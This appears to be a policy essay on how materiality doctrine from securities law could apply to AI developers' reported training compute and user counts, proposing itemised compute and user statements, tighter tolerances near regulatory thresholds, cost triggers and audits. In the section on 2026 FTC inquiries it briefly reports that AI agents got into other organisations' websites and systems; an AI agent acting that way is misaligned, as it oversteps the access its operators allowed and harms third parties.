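In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), staff at the SEC, the US markets regulator, rejected the common assumption among companies and auditors that an error below 5% is immaterial. Their example is a company that overstates its profit by 4% and leaves the error uncorrected because no item is off by more than 5%. The staff accept 5% as a first check, but want companies to then consider the circumstances. A small error may be material if it hides a change in a trend, turns a loss into a profit, conceals a missed forecast, raises managers' bonuses or affects whether the company complies with a regulation. It also matters whether the company could have measured the item precisely or had to estimate it.

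A small omission from a compute figure matters most when it affects compliance with a regulation. The stage of V3's training that let it handle longer documents took about 4% of the chip-hours. If a model took 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP in total, leaving out a stage of that size would give 9.8 × 10^24, and the model would appear to fall below the EU threshold. An investor would hardly notice the difference, but the regulator would not receive a notification. User counts can be even more sensitive to small omissions. LinkedIn's count of 45.2 million logged-in users is less than 0.5% above the EU's threshold for very large platforms.

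Small errors can also reverse a ranking. OpenAI's spring figure for ChatGPT search in the EU was 159.1 million, less than 3% above the 155 million that Microsoft has reported for Bing. If the two figures covered the same months, a 3% error in either could have put the wrong service ahead.

Twitter's monthly users had appeared flat between the first and second quarters of 2017, but its first correction showed a fall from 327 million to 326 million. An error of under 1% had hidden the decline. Both figures are rounded to the nearest million, so the true fall could have been much smaller than a million users. Still, this is the kind of masked trend that the SEC staff had in mind, and Twitter was right to correct the error.

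The staff also expect companies to consider each error separately and then all of them together. Suppose a model took 1.10 × 10^25 FLOP and its developer leaves out three items worth 4% each. Leaving out any one of them would keep the figure above the threshold, but leaving out all three brings it down to 9.7 × 10^24. A company also cannot excuse one error by pointing to another that cancels it. In the staff's example, a company overstates its revenue and its expenses by the same amount, which leaves its profit correct and its accounts materially misleading. A developer could similarly overestimate how fast its chips ran while leaving out synthetic data. The total might be nearly right, but anyone trying to learn how much of the compute was used for synthetic data would be badly misled.

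The bulletin represents the staff's views and isn't a binding rule, but it has lasted well. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that experts told an SEC advisory committee on the bulletin's 25th anniversary that it still worked. One of them was Lynn Turner, the bulletin's architect, who was unlikely to be neutral.

### Silence and half-truths

A company can lawfully keep quiet about a very important fact. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a company whose terminals stored a fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations body capped the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020, and Macquarie didn't discuss the cap in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had cut back on storage, partly because the market for the high-sulphur fuel was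 declining, and its shares fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which bans lies and misleading omissions in connection with buying or selling shares.

The Court ruled unanimously that this rule doesn't cover pure omissions, where a company makes no statement on a subject. It covers half-truths, where a company makes a true statement but holds back information that a listener needs to understand it. Justice Sotomayor compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. The opinion also gives the example of a seller who tells a buyer about two possible new roads near a property but not about a third that might run through the middle of it.

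The size of the fall suggests that investors cared a great deal about the fuel rules, but Moab couldn't win on Macquarie's silence alone. The Court sent the case back and noted that investors could still sue over half-truths. The SEC could also still punish a company for omitting information that its reporting rules require.

In July, OpenAI announced more than one billion active users without saying over what period. An investor could argue that this omission made the announcement a half-truth, but would also have to show that the period mattered. That would be hard if the figure was weekly, as OpenAI's spokesperson later indicated. The same spokesperson declined to give a monthly total, which was silence rather than a half-truth. The statute behind Rule 10b-5 also covers unlisted shares, so it applies to OpenAI even though the company hasn't gone public.

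The Court expressly left open when a statement is misleading enough to be a half-truth. Its examples suggest that a narrowly defined figure becomes a half-truth when the wording implies something wider. A developer that reports the compute for its "final pre-training run" has told readers what the figure covers, even if the run was a small part of the work. DeepSeek's abstract comes closer to a half-truth because it gives an unqualified total for V3's "full training". Google's announcement about the Gemini app seems fine on this point because the sentence includes the word "app". It is harder to say whether "using" an app suggests more than opening it once a month.

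Unfortunately, the distinction rewards companies for publishing less. An investor can sue a company over a misleading user count, but usually has no claim under this rule if the company publishes no count at all. A company can limit the risk most easily by adding the missing qualification, since the rule requires only enough information to keep its statements from misleading people. For a user count, that could be as little as the word "weekly" and a sentence on duplicates.

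Registration statements, which companies file before selling shares to the public, come under a stricter law. Section 11 of the Securities Act covers lies and half-truths, and also the failure to state a fact that the rules require. Anthropic's prospectus is part of such a statement. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* highlights the prospectus's count of more than 1,900 customers that each paid at least $1 million over the past year, nearly double the number in April. Investors could sue if Anthropic's definition of a customer misled them in a way that mattered. But US rules don't specifically require a prospectus to give training compute in FLOP or a count of active users, so a company can leave those out.

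### The new laws on frontier AI

California's and New York's AI laws cover materially misleading statements, but only on a few subjects. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of damage. The bill also bars developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue from misleading people about whether they follow their own published safety framework.

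New York's RAISE Act now uses almost the same words. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced the act's original text with language modelled on California's and dropped the clause on distilled models. The governor signed the change on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Neither ban mentions user counts, and neither law requires developers to publish training compute. The bans probably wouldn't cover a developer's announcement that it had trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if the figure was false. They probably would if the developer added that the model was therefore too small to pose a catastrophic risk.

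Both bans also apply only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. If a company had one model near that threshold and understated its compute, the state's attorney general would have to prove that the true figure was above the threshold before penalising the company for misleading the public. The attorney general would need the same proof to penalise the company for failing to publish the documents that the law requires.

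Even then, only companies with more than $500 million in "gross revenues" face fines, and the laws don't define that phrase. If a developer's customers pay $600 million and cloud providers keep $150 million of it, the developer could be above or below the threshold depending on whether it reports gross or net revenue.

California lawmakers weakened the state's law before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million and added an exception for statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The fine is now at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It will also require large developers to file an ownership statement, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information.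 The New York office in charge can add reporting requirements, so it could ask for compute figures without a new law.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Rule 10b-5 creates the same incentive. The objection is weaker for SB 53, which requires large developers to address the subject in published safety frameworks and risk assessment summaries. The objection still applies to interviews, blog posts and anything else the law doesn't require, including most statements about compute.

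### Answers to European regulators

EU law deals more directly with figures that companies give to regulators. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models for intentionally or negligently giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The Digital Services Act has a similar rule for very large platforms and search engines.

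| Law | Statements covered | When the company is at fault | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, its management and the company's safety framework | Unless it acted in good faith and reasonably | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same | The same | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Answers to the Commission's requests | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
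| EU Digital Services Act | Answers to the Commission's requests, for very large services | Intent or negligence | 1% of worldwide annual sales |

For a company with sales of $20 billion, the maximum penalty would be $600 million under the AI Act, $200 million under the Digital Services Act and $1 million in California. The difference in practice is probably smaller, because regulators rarely impose the maximum.

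Neither EU rule uses the word "material", so a company could in principle break either one with a small error, and the Commission would consider how serious the error was when setting the fine. This suits answers to regulators better than a test based on what matters to investors. But the fines don't apply to press releases. If OpenAI gave the Commission a careful count of EU users and gave journalists a careless worldwide one, the rules would cover only the count given to the Commission.

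They also leave a gap for services below 45 million users, because the Commission can fine only very large services under the Digital Services Act. National regulators supervise the rest, and EU governments must also set penalties for misleading answers from those services. So a company that avoids designation by understating its users may also avoid enforcement by the Commission.

### Consumer protection and the 2026 inquiries

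The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on misleading statements about any product. Under its 1983 policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who are behaving reasonably and to affect their decisions about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from both Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* lists safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards among the subjects of the demands, and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds marketing materials. Eight states also sued OpenAI that month under consumer protection law. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported on 26 October, the day Anthropic's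 prospectus became public, that the FTC wanted the company's executives to testify. By 4 November the agency hadn't announced formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

The inquiry followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents got into other organisations' websites and systems. None of these reports mentions compute or user figures. The marketing materials may well contain user counts, but the FTC would have to show that a misleading count affected customers' decisions. Few subscribers would choose differently if ChatGPT had 1.0 billion weekly users instead of 1.2 billion. Advertisers have a better argument, because the number of people who can see their adverts is a large part of what they pay for.

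### How much error do the compute rules tolerate?

The two tolerances in use for compute are 5% in the Frontier Model Forum's brief and 30% in the Commission's guidelines. The table adds the 20% that Erben and colleagues proposed for minor items, and shows how far above the 10^25 FLOP threshold a model could be while its developer reported a figure just under it.

| Tolerance | What it covers | Highest true figure |
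|---|---|---|
| 5% (Frontier Model Forum) | Shortcuts in the arithmetic | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| 20% (Erben and colleagues, not adopted) | Smaller items the developer doesn't track | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 30% (EU guidelines) | The whole estimate | 1.30 × 10^25 |

If a model's true training compute is 5% or even 30% above the reported figure, the difference is small for someone following the industry as a whole. If training compute grows fourfold a year, 5% is about two weeks of growth and 30% is about ten weeks. A regulator with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP needs to know how many models could be reported below the threshold when their true figure is above it. If models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 3.2 × 10^24 and 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 2% would have a true figure between 10^25 and 1.05 × 10^25, where a 5% gap could matter. About 11% would be between 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25, where a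 30% gap could matter.

That worst case assumes that every developer in the gap underestimates. If honest errors go in both directions, some developers will report figures that are too high and take on duties they could have avoided. The greater danger is that companies will use the margin in only one direction. SEC staff considered this problem in profit reporting and concluded that investors would care if a company made a practice of moving its earnings by just less than the tolerance, because every figure would then contain a margin that managers controlled. They added that deliberate errors can be unlawful even when they are immaterial.

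Applied to compute, that reasoning supports the Commission's condition that a developer must report its best judgement. The rule would be more precise if it also used the SEC staff's distinction between measurements and estimates, because the Commission's margin is the same for both. A developer can read chip-hours from its own logs, so even a 5% error there needs explaining, while a 30% error in the share of rated speed that the chips achieved may be unavoidable.

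The Digital Services Act doesn't set a percentage margin of error for user counts, but the General Court's ruling against Zalando in effect allows overcounting and not undercounting, because the court treated overcounting as harmless.

### Companies judge their own errors

The most practical objection to materiality is that the company making an error usually decides whether it matters. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019) examines companies' replies to 108 letters in which the SEC asked them to justify such decisions about errors disclosed between 2009 and 2015. In most cases, managers had judged an error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings. In half of the replies, the error had distorted at least one period's earnings by 23.7% or more.

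Many companies explained this by arguing that earnings were unusually low that period, which made any error look large. That can be a good argument, since a $1 million mistake is 50% of a $2 million profit and may still be trivial for the business. But when the researchers compared those periods with others, 17% to 26% of the claims looked suspect, and the SEC hadn't challenged any of them. It challenged only about 16% of the explanations on any ground. In about 40% of the explanations, the company admitted to at least one of the warning signs in the 1999 bulletin and still concluded that the error was immaterial.

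This evidence is less damning than it sounds because the SEC tends to ask about larger and more complicated errors, so the sample contains many difficult cases. Acito and colleagues also found that managers usually disclosed how big an error was, even when it made them look bad, and saw only limited signs of manipulation. Having to give reasons in writing seems to help, since the letters become public after the SEC finishes its review. But managers most often failed to discuss whether they could have measured the item precisely, which is the factor that matters most for compute.

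AI companies would have even more freedom to decide what matters than the companies in the study. Outside auditors check a listed company's accounts, but nobody routinely checks a FLOP estimate or a count of weekly users. The best response is to leave less to judgement where a legal threshold exists. An error or omission that changes whether a model or service crosses a threshold is material by definition, however small it is. That wouldn't help with figures that no law uses, such as a worldwide user count, where somebody would still have to decide which errors and omissions matter.

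### Investors aren't the only readers

A second objection is that "important to a reasonable investor" is the wrong test for a regulator or a citizen. The SEC staff made a similar point about their own bulletin, writing that it doesn't offer definitive guidance on materiality in other contexts, such as judging whether auditors are independent (Federal Register, 1999).

Investors may even prefer the misleading figure. If a developer reports 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.26 × 10^25, its shareholders save the cost of complying with the EU's duties for models above 10^25 FLOP. They would lose money if the Commission found the error and fined the company. But a test based on their interests captures the public harm only indirectly. A company's total compute might matter most to someone tracking concentrated power, yet be irrelevant to the share price.

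The objection is right about investors, but the test can also work for other readers. The Supreme Court asked what a reasonable shareholder needed in order to vote, because voting was the decision at stake. A regulator has to decide whether a model falls under its rules, and an advertiser has to decide how much to pay. The test for each is whether the missing fact would significantly change the information they were using, and the answers will often differ. A 20% error in ChatGPT search's latest EU figure of 185.6 million would not change its status as a very large search engine, but it would change the price of an advertising campaign or OpenAI's share of the supervisory fee.

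The public is the hardest case because its members aren't all making the same decision. One person who reads that a chatbot has a billion users wants to know which chatbot to try, while another wants to know whether one company has too much influence over what people read. Members of the public also can't sue under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A fixed definition printed next to the figure would probably serve them better than a legal test of what they consider important.

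### Proving intent

Companies can also escape liability if a law requires proof that they meant to mislead. Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 have to show fraud, and executives seldom write down that they chose a definition to deceive people. But Section 11 and the EU rules also cover careless mistakes, and the FTC doesn't need to prove intent.

Intent can also help to show that an error was material. The SEC staff reason that managers who deliberately adjust a figure presumably believe the adjustment will matter to readers. The company's own documents may directly prove intent. Suppose a developer tells the Commission that a model took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, while a planning document from the same month gives 1.2 × 10^25. The difference might be innocent, for example if the plan included abandoned runs, but the company would have to explain it. Switching to a new method of counting compute just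 before a model reached the threshold would also be suspicious.

It is harder to judge an executive who picks a flattering definition and sincerely believes it is fair. Rogers and colleagues found that people who mislead with true statements tend to feel honest, so a test of good faith alone would excuse many of them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a statement to be reasonable under the circumstances as well as made in good faith. An attorney general could therefore concede that the executive was sincere and still argue that no careful company would have published the figure without saying what it left out.

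## What would precise reporting rules for compute and users look like?

A company can't easily leave an item out of a figure if it has to fill in a form with a line for it. For compute, Casper and colleagues recommended that developers file an itemised report that an auditor could check, and that they justify every estimate and exemption in it. Their paper has no sample report, but the invented model and the invented service have enough numbers to fill one in.

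### A compute statement

The statement below follows the EU's rules on which compute counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is 10. The example did not previously include compute for testing, so the table assumes 0.1 for it. The ranges are also invented.

| Line | Best estimate | Range | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.4 | 7.6–9.2 | Yes |
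| Post-training | 1.2 | 1.0–1.4 | Yes |
| Synthetic data, samples kept | 0.3 | 0.27–0.33 | Yes |
| Synthetic data, samples discarded | 2.7 | 2.4–3.0 | Yes |
| Another company's model used as a starting point | 0 | – | Yes |
| Work that fits no other line | 0 | – | Yes |
| Total for the threshold | 12.6 | 11.3–13.9 | |
| Abandoned run | 2.0 | 1.8–2.2 | No, because the final model uses none of its parameters |
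| Training of the teacher model | 50 | 40–60 | No, because the guidelines exclude teachers |
| Tests and monitoring | 0.1 | 0.1 | No, because they didn't change the model |
| Total of every line | 64.7 | 53–76 | |

The developer would attach a note on its method. For pre-training, it would write that 4,096 H100 chips ran for 60 days at about 40% of their rated speed, and that the reported range comes from measured speeds of 36% to 44%. It would add that the design-based formula, with 200 billion parameters and 7 trillion tokens, also gives 8.4 × 10^24 operations.

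If the developer announced only the 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP that the EU's narrower definition gives, a reporter could look up the statement and see that this number leaves out the synthetic data.

Compute that fits no listed category would count in full. This follows the reasoning of the Zalando judgment, which let the Commission count every visitor the shop couldn't classify. A developer that invented a new kind of training would have to count the compute it used until the regulator created a category for it. Otherwise, every new technique would start out exempt.

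Many companies would struggle to fill in the line for another company's model. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) points out that Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train its Qwen models, which other firms build on. If California counts the original model's compute, a company like Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively, could become a "frontier developer" by fine-tuning a large enough model for customer service. If California doesn't count it, a company could build a very capable product on someone else's model and avoid the law. Curl would count the combined compute but cover only companies with a substantial AI development business. A company using Qwen could enter an estimate with a wide range and name the model, so that the regulator could ask Alibaba.

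Regulators with different rules could all calculate their totals from this statement. The activities on California's list add up to 9.6, the EU total is 12.6, and Casper and colleagues' rule gives 64.6. Curl thinks California may eventually need to count teacher models as well. The state could do so by adding one more line to its total, and developers wouldn't have to report anything new. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that compliance will get harder for developers if five or ten more states adopt their own definitions, and recommends a common standard. States could all require the same lines even if they disagree about which ones to count.

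### A user statement

In the statement for the invented service, a user is someone who sent at least one prompt during a calendar month. The company excludes the bots it recognises from the count.

| Line | Users (millions) | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-in accounts | 40 | The company's logs |
| Logged-out identifiers | 20 | Cookies |
| Duplicates among the logged-out identifiers | −10 (−7 to −13) | A survey of volunteers |
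| People who use the service directly | 50 (47–53) | The three lines above |
| People who use the model only through other firms' apps (API traffic) | 12 (8–16) | Those firms' counts, adjusted for overlap |
| People who meet the model only inside the company's other products (embedded use) | 0 | The company has no other products |
| People the model reaches | 62 (55–69) | The three lines above |

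For a company like Google, the line for embedded use would be very large, and it would need its own trigger for counting someone as a user. The European Union's *Annex DMA*, which contains the Digital Markets Act's counting rules, already sets a separate trigger for each kind of service, and it counts anyone who sees an advert as a user of the advertising service. People see AI summaries above ordinary search results in much the same way, so the embedded line could include everyone who sees one, as long as the company doesn't present them as people who chose to use AI.

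The annex also requires a company to treat services as distinct if people use them for different purposes, even when it offers them as one integrated product. If regulators applied that rule to AI, Google might have to keep separate counts for AI Mode and ordinary Search after merging them. Google could reasonably reply that people use both to look things up.

The company would publish a weekly figure next to the monthly one. If its users came back as often as Meta's did in 2024, 50 million monthly users would correspond to about 23 million weekly ones. Carbon reporting already requires two figures where one would mislead, but companies put the more flattering one in their headlines. A rule for user counts could require a company that quotes either figure in public to quote the other with it.

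The Stripchat case shows why companies should report each deduction on its own line. According to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026), the site's owner, Technius, removed duplicate visitors and then took off another 49% for people who had looked at one page and left, which gave about 31 million users. The Commission thought the count of unique visitors already left out such people, so it rejected the second deduction and used about 62 million. Taking 49% off 62 million leaves 31.6 million, so this deduction accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two figures. The General Court accepted the Commission's approach on 14 October 2026 and held that it didn't have to work out a better percentage itself, because Technius hadn't done so.

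### A log of changed definitions

Suppose the invented service counted only signed-in accounts until May and has counted everyone who uses it directly since June. It would publish the change, the reason for it and the earlier figure counted both ways.

| Definition | January (millions) | June (millions) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-in accounts only | 36 | 40 | 11% |
| Everyone who uses the service directly | 45 | 50 | 11% |
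| As first published, with no recalculation | 36 | 50 | 39% |

The same log would work for compute. If the developer of the invented model had previously counted only the synthetic samples it kept, the log would list 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP under the old rule and 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP under the new one.

The SEC already suggests recalculating old figures after a big change in how they are calculated, and itemised statements make this much easier. A company that has saved the total for each line every month can add the lines up differently without keeping data about individuals. Twitter couldn't correct most of its old figures because it had deleted the data behind them.

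Writing about audits, Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late if a company doesn't keep records as it works. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require large developers to keep the full report of their yearly safety audit for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards. The same period would suit compute and user records.

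A recalculated figure shouldn't change an old legal decision. In 2024, Technius revised its method and put Stripchat's users for the original period at about 37 million, below the EU's threshold of 45 million. The General Court held that this couldn't affect the 2023 designation, because the Commission has to decide on the data it has at the time. That seems right, because if later corrections counted, a company could submit a careless figure, wait for the decision and then produce a better one.

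### A tolerance that shrinks near a threshold

The Commission allows the same 30% margin for compute whether a model is far below the threshold or just under it. A stricter rule would allow an error of 30% or the distance to the threshold, whichever is smaller. A developer that reported 5 × 10^24 FLOP would get the full 30%, while one that reported 9.7 × 10^24 would get only 3%. The invented model, at 1.26 × 10^25, would get 21%.

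A developer that can't be that precise would have to treat its model as above the threshold. If its estimates can be 30% too low, it would have to notify the Commission from about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If it keeps good logs and its estimates can be only 5% too low, it wouldn't have to notify until about 9.5 × 10^24. Developers would therefore benefit from measuring carefully, which they don't under the current margin.

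This would be hard on developers that are honestly unsure. With the same even spread of models used to test the 30% margin, about 11% of models would fall between 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the threshold, and their developers would have to notify unless they could narrow their range. The Commission could soften the rule by accepting provisional notifications, which a developer could withdraw once training had finished and the logs were complete.

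The same rule would work for users. If everyone who used the invented service directly lived in the EU, the count of 50 million would be 11% above the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million. The whole range of 47–53 million would also be above it. Without the survey of volunteers, the company would know only that it had between 40 and 60 million users, and it would have to accept designation. A service with 42 million real users would therefore have a good reason to pay for the survey.

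No law uses worldwide user counts, but companies often set their own thresholds by announcing that they have passed a round number. A company whose count could be off by 5% can't know that it has passed a billion users until the count reaches about 1.05 billion. A materiality rule could treat the claim "more than a billion" as false until then.

### Cost as a second trigger

Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for compute and cost, and crossing either would trigger legal duties. Otherwise, a developer can reduce one by increasing the other. Generating data with a model takes a lot of compute but little money, while paying people to write it takes a lot of money and no compute. Each measure can also serve as a check on the other. A developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much compute they took, but it has an invoice showing what they cost.

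The invented model's pre-training took about 5.9 million chip-hours, which would cost $11.8 million at $2 an hour. The developer could get under the compute threshold by publishing its synthetic data, but that wouldn't change the cost, so a $10 million cost threshold would still cover the model. A developer with cheap chips could get under the cost threshold, though. Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses only spending. According to Reason Foundation, it would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

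The FRONTIER Act would count a company as a large developer only if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A company could avoid the extra duties by staying under any one of these thresholds, whereas under Casper and colleagues' rule it would have to stay under both limits. The bill's approach spares small companies but is easier to avoid.

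The bill counts money spent on AI development whether a company records it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years, so a company couldn't change its total by changing its bookkeeping. But the bill doesn't define "gross revenues", so it doesn't settle the dispute over OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods of counting revenue.

### What to fix in law, and what to revise

The Commission still hasn't set a binding method for the Digital Services Act's user counts, and the October judgment held that the lack of one doesn't make the Act unlawful. The user-count rule can still work badly, though. Stripchat had three figures for the same months (31, 37 and 62 million), and the Act's threshold fell between them.

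The Digital Markets Act's annex is a better model. A company has to explain how it counts users, say where that count might be too high or too low, and describe what it did to address this. If the Commission doubts the result, the company has to provide data based on a different measure.

The main argument against fixing a method in law is that the method will go out of date. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom (2026), says that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Fathom wants the government to license competing organisations that check AI companies and improve their own methods. That may be sensible for safety tests, which are changing fast, but it would be a mistake for figures that people want to compare. If these organisations each counted compute in their own way, a developer could hire the one whose method gave the lowest count.

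Legislators could fix in the law itself the lines of the statement, the duty to publish and the rule that unclassified work counts. A regulator could then revise the thresholds and technical methods through delegated acts, as the General Court required for the EU's supervisory fees.

The proposals differ on how often to revise the rules. Casper and colleagues suggest every three or six months. California's Department of Technology must assess developments every year, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years. Yearly seems about right, because with more frequent revisions, a developer that spends six months on a model could start under one rule and finish under another. The rules in force when pre-training begins should apply throughout.

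The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but never lower them. That protects companies from a sudden expansion of the law, but the Institute for Law and AI warns that better algorithms can make compute thresholds obsolete. If developers learn to build an equally capable model with half the compute, a threshold meant to cover that model has to fall.

### Outside audits

Legislators are starting to require outside audits of AI companies, but not of their compute and user figures. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement applies from January 2028 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor checks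 whether the company complies with the law. OpenAI has also endorsed mandatory outside reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, and they couldn't knowingly "convey a false impression" about any subject the report must cover. That wording would cover half-truths as well as lies, although it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The required subjects include the model's release date, the languages it supports and its risk assessments, but not training compute or user numbers. Congress could extend the ban to both by adding them to the list.

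*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most extensive access for auditors, covering a company's training processes, compute allocation records and staff. It describes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches current best practice and relies heavily on information the company provides. The paper recommends that the most advanced developers soon adopt the second level, which gives auditors more confidential access and relies less on the company's word. It also recommends a body that supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the US.

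Auditing compute should be easier than auditing safety. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to design tests of AI systems that reliably measure what the testers want. An auditor of the invented model's statement would mostly check chip logs, invoices and arithmetic, which accountants do routinely. The hard part would be judging whether the developer had put each job on the right line of the statement.

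Companies usually pay their own auditors, who may be reluctant to upset them. The Digital Services Act's audits offer some reassurance that auditors can still be critical. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), Pornhub's auditor rejected the company's reasons for not checking ages across the whole site and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub still refuses to introduce the checks, so an honest audit doesn't help much unless a regulator acts on it.

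California's SB 53 relies on this combination. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to disclose their practices while giving government bodies the power to verify them, and says the state needs to strengthen its capacity to do so.

### Trade secrets

Developers could object that the compute statement would help their rivals. A competitor reading the invented model's statement would learn that the developer discarded nine synthetic samples for each one it kept, and that the teacher model took about six times as much compute as the student's pre-training. Both facts would help someone design a training run.

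The FRONTIER Act has workable rules for protecting trade secrets in its own reports. A developer may black them out if it describes what it removed, gives its reasons, keeps the information for five years and sends the government a full copy. It may also make its auditors read sensitive material on its premises and restrict their notes. A compute statement could follow the same rules, but the developer could hide only the number on a line, not the line itself. It would always have to publish the total counted toward the threshold and the combined size of everything it excluded, which would be 12.6 and 52.1 for the invented model.

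That would still leave outsiders dependent on the regulator to check the details, but it would have prevented the confusion over DeepSeek's R1. A reader who saw $294,000 next to a much larger excluded amount would have known to ask what had been excluded. DeepSeek published many of these details voluntarily, which suggests that they aren't always valuable secrets. But DeepSeek gives its models away, so companies that sell access to theirs may have more to lose from disclosure.

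### Privacy and logged-out users

A company would have to track people across devices to remove every duplicate from a count of logged-out users, and the Digital Markets Act's annex gives companies no legal basis for that. Companies therefore can't count people exactly, and a rule requiring them to would be harmful.

A survey would estimate duplicates well enough for most purposes. Suppose the invented company checks 1,000 logged-out identifiers belonging to volunteers and finds that half are duplicates. The sampling error is about three percentage points either way, or 0.6 million out of 20 million. The bigger worry is that people who log out to protect their privacy are the least likely to volunteer. The user statement therefore gives a range of plus or minus 3 million, though that figure is itself a guess. The company would also publish the raw count of 20 million, so readers who distrusted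 the survey could ignore it.

### New loopholes

Every line in the statement creates a new distinction that companies could exploit. A developer could train several candidate models and report the rejected ones as abandoned runs. It could have a model answer a million questions as a "test" and later train on the good answers. It could shift compute from the student model, which counts, to the teacher model, which doesn't. A chatbot operator could make its app send an automatic prompt whenever someone opens it, so that everyone who opened the app would count as a user.

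Some of these problems have simple fixes. Test answers that end up in training data would move to the synthetic data line, and automatic prompts wouldn't count.

The form's main advantage is that it still shows the work a developer moves out of the total. A regulator could see that a developer's teacher models had grown from two to six times the size of its students over two years, and could ask why. It could also ask questions automatically whenever the excluded lines add up to more than the counted ones, as they do for the invented model. The Commission can already designate a model below the threshold, but it needs information to know which models to examine.

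A developer that wants to cheat would then have to list work on the wrong line of a signed statement. Filing a false statement with a regulator is usually illegal, unlike choosing a flattering definition.

### The cost of reporting

Filling in the statement would be a small expense for a company that has just spent $11.8 million on chips. The EU guidelines already require developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. A developer whose total was clearly below a third of the threshold could report a single figure, which would spare almost everyone who fine-tunes existing models from filing the full statement.

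The regulator's staff may be the tighter limit. The European Commission spent €46.1 million on enforcing the Digital Services Act in 2025, when it supervised about two dozen very large services. Spending covered by the companies' fees was €15.7 million below forecast, and about half of that gap arose because recruitment took longer than planned. A regulator that receives hundreds of itemised statements and can't hire people to read them will learn little. Requiring a machine-readable format, as the FRONTIER Act would for its model reports, would at least let software flag totals that don't add up.

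### False records and the limits of compute

A precise form can't reveal that someone has falsified the records behind it. Suppose the invented model's developer reports 40 days of pre-training instead of 60 and cuts the number of training tokens by a third to match. Both ways of estimating compute would still agree, at 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total for the threshold would be 9.8 × 10^24. If the developer rented its chips, an auditor could find about $3.9 million of unexplained charges on the cloud provider's invoices. If it owned them, the auditor would have little evidence except electricity use and staff willing to talk. Brundage and colleagues think only their highest level of assurance, which isn't yet feasible, would let auditors rule out serious deception.

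Even an accurate count of compute is not a good measure of what a model can do. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that better data, better algorithms and more work after pre-training can all improve a model without much extra compute. It cites Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, which performed worse than a newer one with 8 billion. Cohere develops AI models, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but the example is fair. The paper recommends clearer standards for counting FLOP and thresholds that track the highest scores on regularly updated tests.

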